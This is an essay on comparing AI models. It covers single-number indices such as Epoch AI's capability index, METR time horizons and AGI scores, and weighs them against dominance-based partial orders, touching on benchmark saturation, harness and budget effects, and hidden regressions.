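A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

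Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, without using release dates or computing power. A model gets a high score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

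Every slope in this formula is positive, so a model with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If the formula described AI models exactly, then apart from noise, the model with the higher index would dominate the other on every benchmark, and the partial order would be total. Crossings too large to be noise are therefore evidence that one dimension is not enough to describe the models.

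Models with nearly equal overall scores can differ widely on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page of results for that model, lists its index score as 152, against 151 for an OpenAI model from October 2025. Yet the OpenAI model leads by 48% to 14% on chess puzzles, and by 56% to 34% and 20% to 5% on two mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

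Scores on the index can also change after publication. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166, three points below its later score. New results for Astra may explain this, but Epoch AI notes that each refit uses all the data, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. The page for Opus 4.5 lists the best score of any model as 173, not 174. Such small revisions matter little for a long trend but could easily change the order of two models with close scores.

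An index score only has meaning relative to other scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. A percentile curve could show how far short they fall if each task's scores were normalised by the score of acceptable human work. The share of tasks on which a model scored 1 or above would then be the share on which an employer could accept its work.

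### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long each task takes people with the relevant skills, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

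This unit is easier to understand than an index point, and it gives a simple trend. Krsteski and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and note that the estimate rests on 170 tasks.

The horizon depends on the chosen success rate, and two models can change places when that rate changes. For example:

| Model | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 50% success |
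|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Second | 2 hours | 4 hours |

By the usual measure, the first model's horizon is twice the second's, but the second is more reliable on short tasks. Their curves cross at a task length of about 2.8 hours, where each succeeds two thirds of the time.

A percentile curve of pass/fail results would not reveal this, because it shows only the overall pass rate. A better method is to group the tasks by length and rank one model above another only if its success rate is at least as high in every group. The two models in the table would then be incomparable, and a user with mostly one-hour jobs would know to pick the second.

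The horizon is also hard to measure when models succeed at nearly every task. The UK AI Security Institute has reported time horizons under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

### The AGI score and its revision

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people directly. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities based on a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts tests that psychologists give to people, and awards up to 10 points for each ability.

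| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

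The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists no newer model.

GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at seven abilities and equal at three, so it dominates GPT-4 ability by ability, and changing the equal weights can't put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's total of 57% does depend on the weights. If long-term storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 32%.

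The score for each ability is capped at 10 points, the level of a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but this result could not have raised the model's mathematics score here above GPT-5's. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI but makes the score a poor tool for tracking progress beyond that level.

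Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for a missing ability. A system with no long-term memory should not count as more than halfway to general intelligence, he argues, since weak memory limits everything else. His alternative uses *power means*. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p other than zero, the power mean is

((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

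With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. Take a system that scores 0% on one ability and 100% on another. Its average is 50%, its power mean with p = 0.5 is 25%, and its geometric mean, which takes the place of the formula at p = 0, is 0%. Fourati averages the power means over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
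|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(He uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the previous table.)

A power mean never falls when a score rises, and it doesn't depend on which ability each score belongs to. A system that dominates another therefore has a power mean at least as high for every p. The revision is thus consistent with dominance, but it adds a judgement about how much a weakness should lower the overall score. Like second-order dominance, it gives more weight to a gain at a low score than to the same gain at a high one.

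The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, but GPT-5's is 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten abilities, the geometric mean depends on the tenth root of that number, so making the number a thousand times larger would double the 16%. He also argues that 24% matches GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles, better than 58% does. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and a harder or easier test would have matched a different measure.

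Fourati's objection to the average is still good. When he simulates raising GPT-5's score for long-term storage from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average rises by only 3 points, while his measure rises much more. A report based on dominance would state separately that GPT-5 is nowhere worse than GPT-4 and that its lowest score is still zero.

### Splitting the Epoch index

Another response to uneven abilities is to publish several indices. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

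In Lee's comparison of two leading models on these scores, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A partial order over mathematics and software engineering would leave the models unranked, because each model leads in one of the fields. That result is more useful to a software company than Astra's two-point overall lead.

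The separate scores cannot show which field is improving faster. Suppose ability in mathematics grew twice as fast as general ability. Scores on mathematics benchmarks would rise quickly for each point of general capability, so the general fit would give those benchmarks steep slopes. Re-estimating capability in mathematics with the same slopes would then produce scores that rise at the general pace. Epoch AI warns readers about this, but adds that sudden jumps in one field remain visible.

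Another extension of the index, from 2026, estimates four abilities at once and includes people as well as models. Most people find ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can produce both orders. The four abilities identified from the data were abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and traditional question answering.

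Estimating four abilities takes much more data than estimating one, and results existed for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. At first, repeated fits found different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family tend to improve, and that a committee of experts is at least as good as one of its members at everything. The assumptions about people form a partial order, with some groups deliberately left unranked. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. For now, the extension is more useful as evidence that one axis is too few than as a guide to each model's position on the four axes.

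### The case for one number

The main reason to accept a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Krsteski and colleagues calculated capability scores from their own collection of public results, and the resulting ranking correlated with the Epoch index at 0.84. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 on nearly any reasonable measure, and listing the few exceptions may only distract from the trend.

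A single scale can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which Epoch AI listed as an advantage when it introduced the index. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the fitted difficulties allow a comparison of A with C. Dominance does not allow this comparison, because it requires scores on the same tasks. Benchmarks tend to become too easy within a few years, so tracking progress over a longer period requires combining results from overlapping benchmarks.

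Forecasts also need a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the method behind the index, uses that method to project future capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms improve and look for sudden accelerations. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 equals about four months of progress. A partial order could show that newer agents dominate older ones, but not how fast progress was.

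Epoch AI adds that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

These rates depend on the assumed S-shaped formula. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, reshape the benchmark curves to match, and fit the results equally well. This would change the rate of progress without changing the order of the models. An acceleration on the index is therefore best treated as a reason to look for one in other measures.

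Single numbers are also least dependable for the top models, which readers watch most closely. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on the company's general index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, but Astra was two points ahead on Epoch AI's index. The two results can both be correct because the indexes summarize different benchmarks. Sampling error also matters. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and a two-point lead is small compared with intervals that wide.

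It seems reasonable to use an index for trends over years and dominance for comparing one release with the next. Forecasters who want more detail than an index gives can also plot separate trend lines for a few fixed percentiles, as in the XLand work, which tracked participation, the 10th percentile and the median. If the median rose while the 10th percentile stayed flat, an average would still go up, but the forecast for work that cannot tolerate failures would be much less optimistic.

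### Tasks that become too easy

A fixed task set eventually becomes too easy to show further progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. No successor can dominate Astra on ExploitBench, because it can at best tie, and a single failed task would put it below Astra.

Results just under the ceiling are hardly more informative. Suppose an old agent scores 0.9 on one task and 1 on the other nine. To dominate it, a new agent must score 1 on any nine tasks and above 0.9 on the remaining one. If it makes small errors on two tasks, it cannot dominate, even if it would be much better at harder tasks. Whether it dominates may depend on chance or on a faulty question.

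The obvious solution is to add harder tasks. If the evaluator also drops the easy ones, they will miss any later agent that fails at something its predecessors did well, even though dropping them does not affect a full-range comparison of two agents that both have perfect scores on them. This is already happening to some extent. In the four-ability extension, the eight benchmarks most typical of question answering had no results for any model released after mid-2024, so nobody can tell from those data whether newer models have improved, stayed level or got worse.

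Tests also saturate at different times for different kinds of work. Krsteski and colleagues find that tests of calling software functions are largely saturated, that agents have improved fastest at programming, and that office workflows remain the hardest. If a task set had equal numbers of each, new agents would soon score near the maximum on many of the tasks, and only the lower percentiles of their scores would still separate them.

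### The same model with different software and budgets

An agent includes the software around the model, and changes to that software can look like progress. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two ARC-AGI-3 results from the organisation that runs the benchmark. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. If an evaluator tested an old model with the first harness and a new one with the second, the new model could appear to be years ahead even if the two were identical.

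Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt sent through its API, Fable 5 gave no answer. Evaluators could count this as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Counting those tasks as failures puts about eight percentiles of Fable 5's percentile curve at zero, so it cannot dominate any predecessor with fewer zeros. If Opus 4.8 answers them, the curve measures the two models combined. Both curves are legitimate, but an evaluator has to use the same rule for every agent and state it.

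Results also depend on how much an agent may spend. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort settings, Astra used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so it cost roughly the same overall and scored two points higher on the coding index. It matched Claude Fable 5 on that index at less than half the cost per task, a difference that scores alone would not show.

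One way to include cost is to run every agent at several budgets and rank one above another only if it does at least as well at every budget. This would leave more pairs unranked, since some agents do well on a small budget and then stop improving, while others need a large budget to do well. The AdA team used the same kind of order, with numbers of trials instead of budgets. METR has proposed a single number for the same purpose, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

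Prices change fast enough to affect comparisons within a single year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. If the limit is set in dollars, a new agent can therefore dominate an old one partly because the same budget buys more attempts. A buyer will want to count that as progress. To learn whether models can do things that were previously impossible at any price, one should also compare them at budgets so high that further spending makes little difference.

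### Regressions and unpublished scores

Because sorting discards the names of the tasks, a new agent can dominate its predecessor and still lose the ability to add up an invoice, which would matter to a company that uses it for invoices. The reporting procedure therefore includes every task score, and an evaluator should list the tasks on which the new agent did worse.

Comparing fields separately catches the larger cases. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The overall result also depends on which fields were chosen. The team deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, where it expects the strongest models to make less difference.

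Some methods of tracking the frontier cannot show regressions. For each quarter, Krsteski and colleagues take the highest success rate on each task among all agents whose models had been released by then. Because the set of agents only grows, this combined frontier can never fall on any task. It is a fair measure of what somebody could achieve by choosing the best agent for each task, but no single agent necessarily performs that well. If each new release gained two skills and lost one, the combined frontier would show only the gains.

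The biggest practical obstacle is that outsiders often lack the necessary scores. Epoch AI publishes one result per benchmark, not one per task. METR has released results for each task, but only for its set of 170. Running everything again is expensive. Krsteski and colleagues cite a figure of about $40,000 for a large, up-to-date comparison. They also cite a finding that language models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual questions. On pass/fail questions, such models have identical percentile curves, so measuring how much they differ requires the scores for each question.

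*Messier*, Krsteski and colleagues' collection, makes some of these comparisons possible now. It holds 923,158 records from 745 agents on 11,891 tasks, but coverage is uneven, and several professional benchmarks have results for only five agents. TerminalBench may be the most promising part for studying dominance. It has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and the collection contains about 62,000 runs from 146 agents, or nearly five runs per agent and task on average. That is enough to give most tasks a graded success rate instead of a single pass or fail, which would help show how many of those agents are really incomparable.
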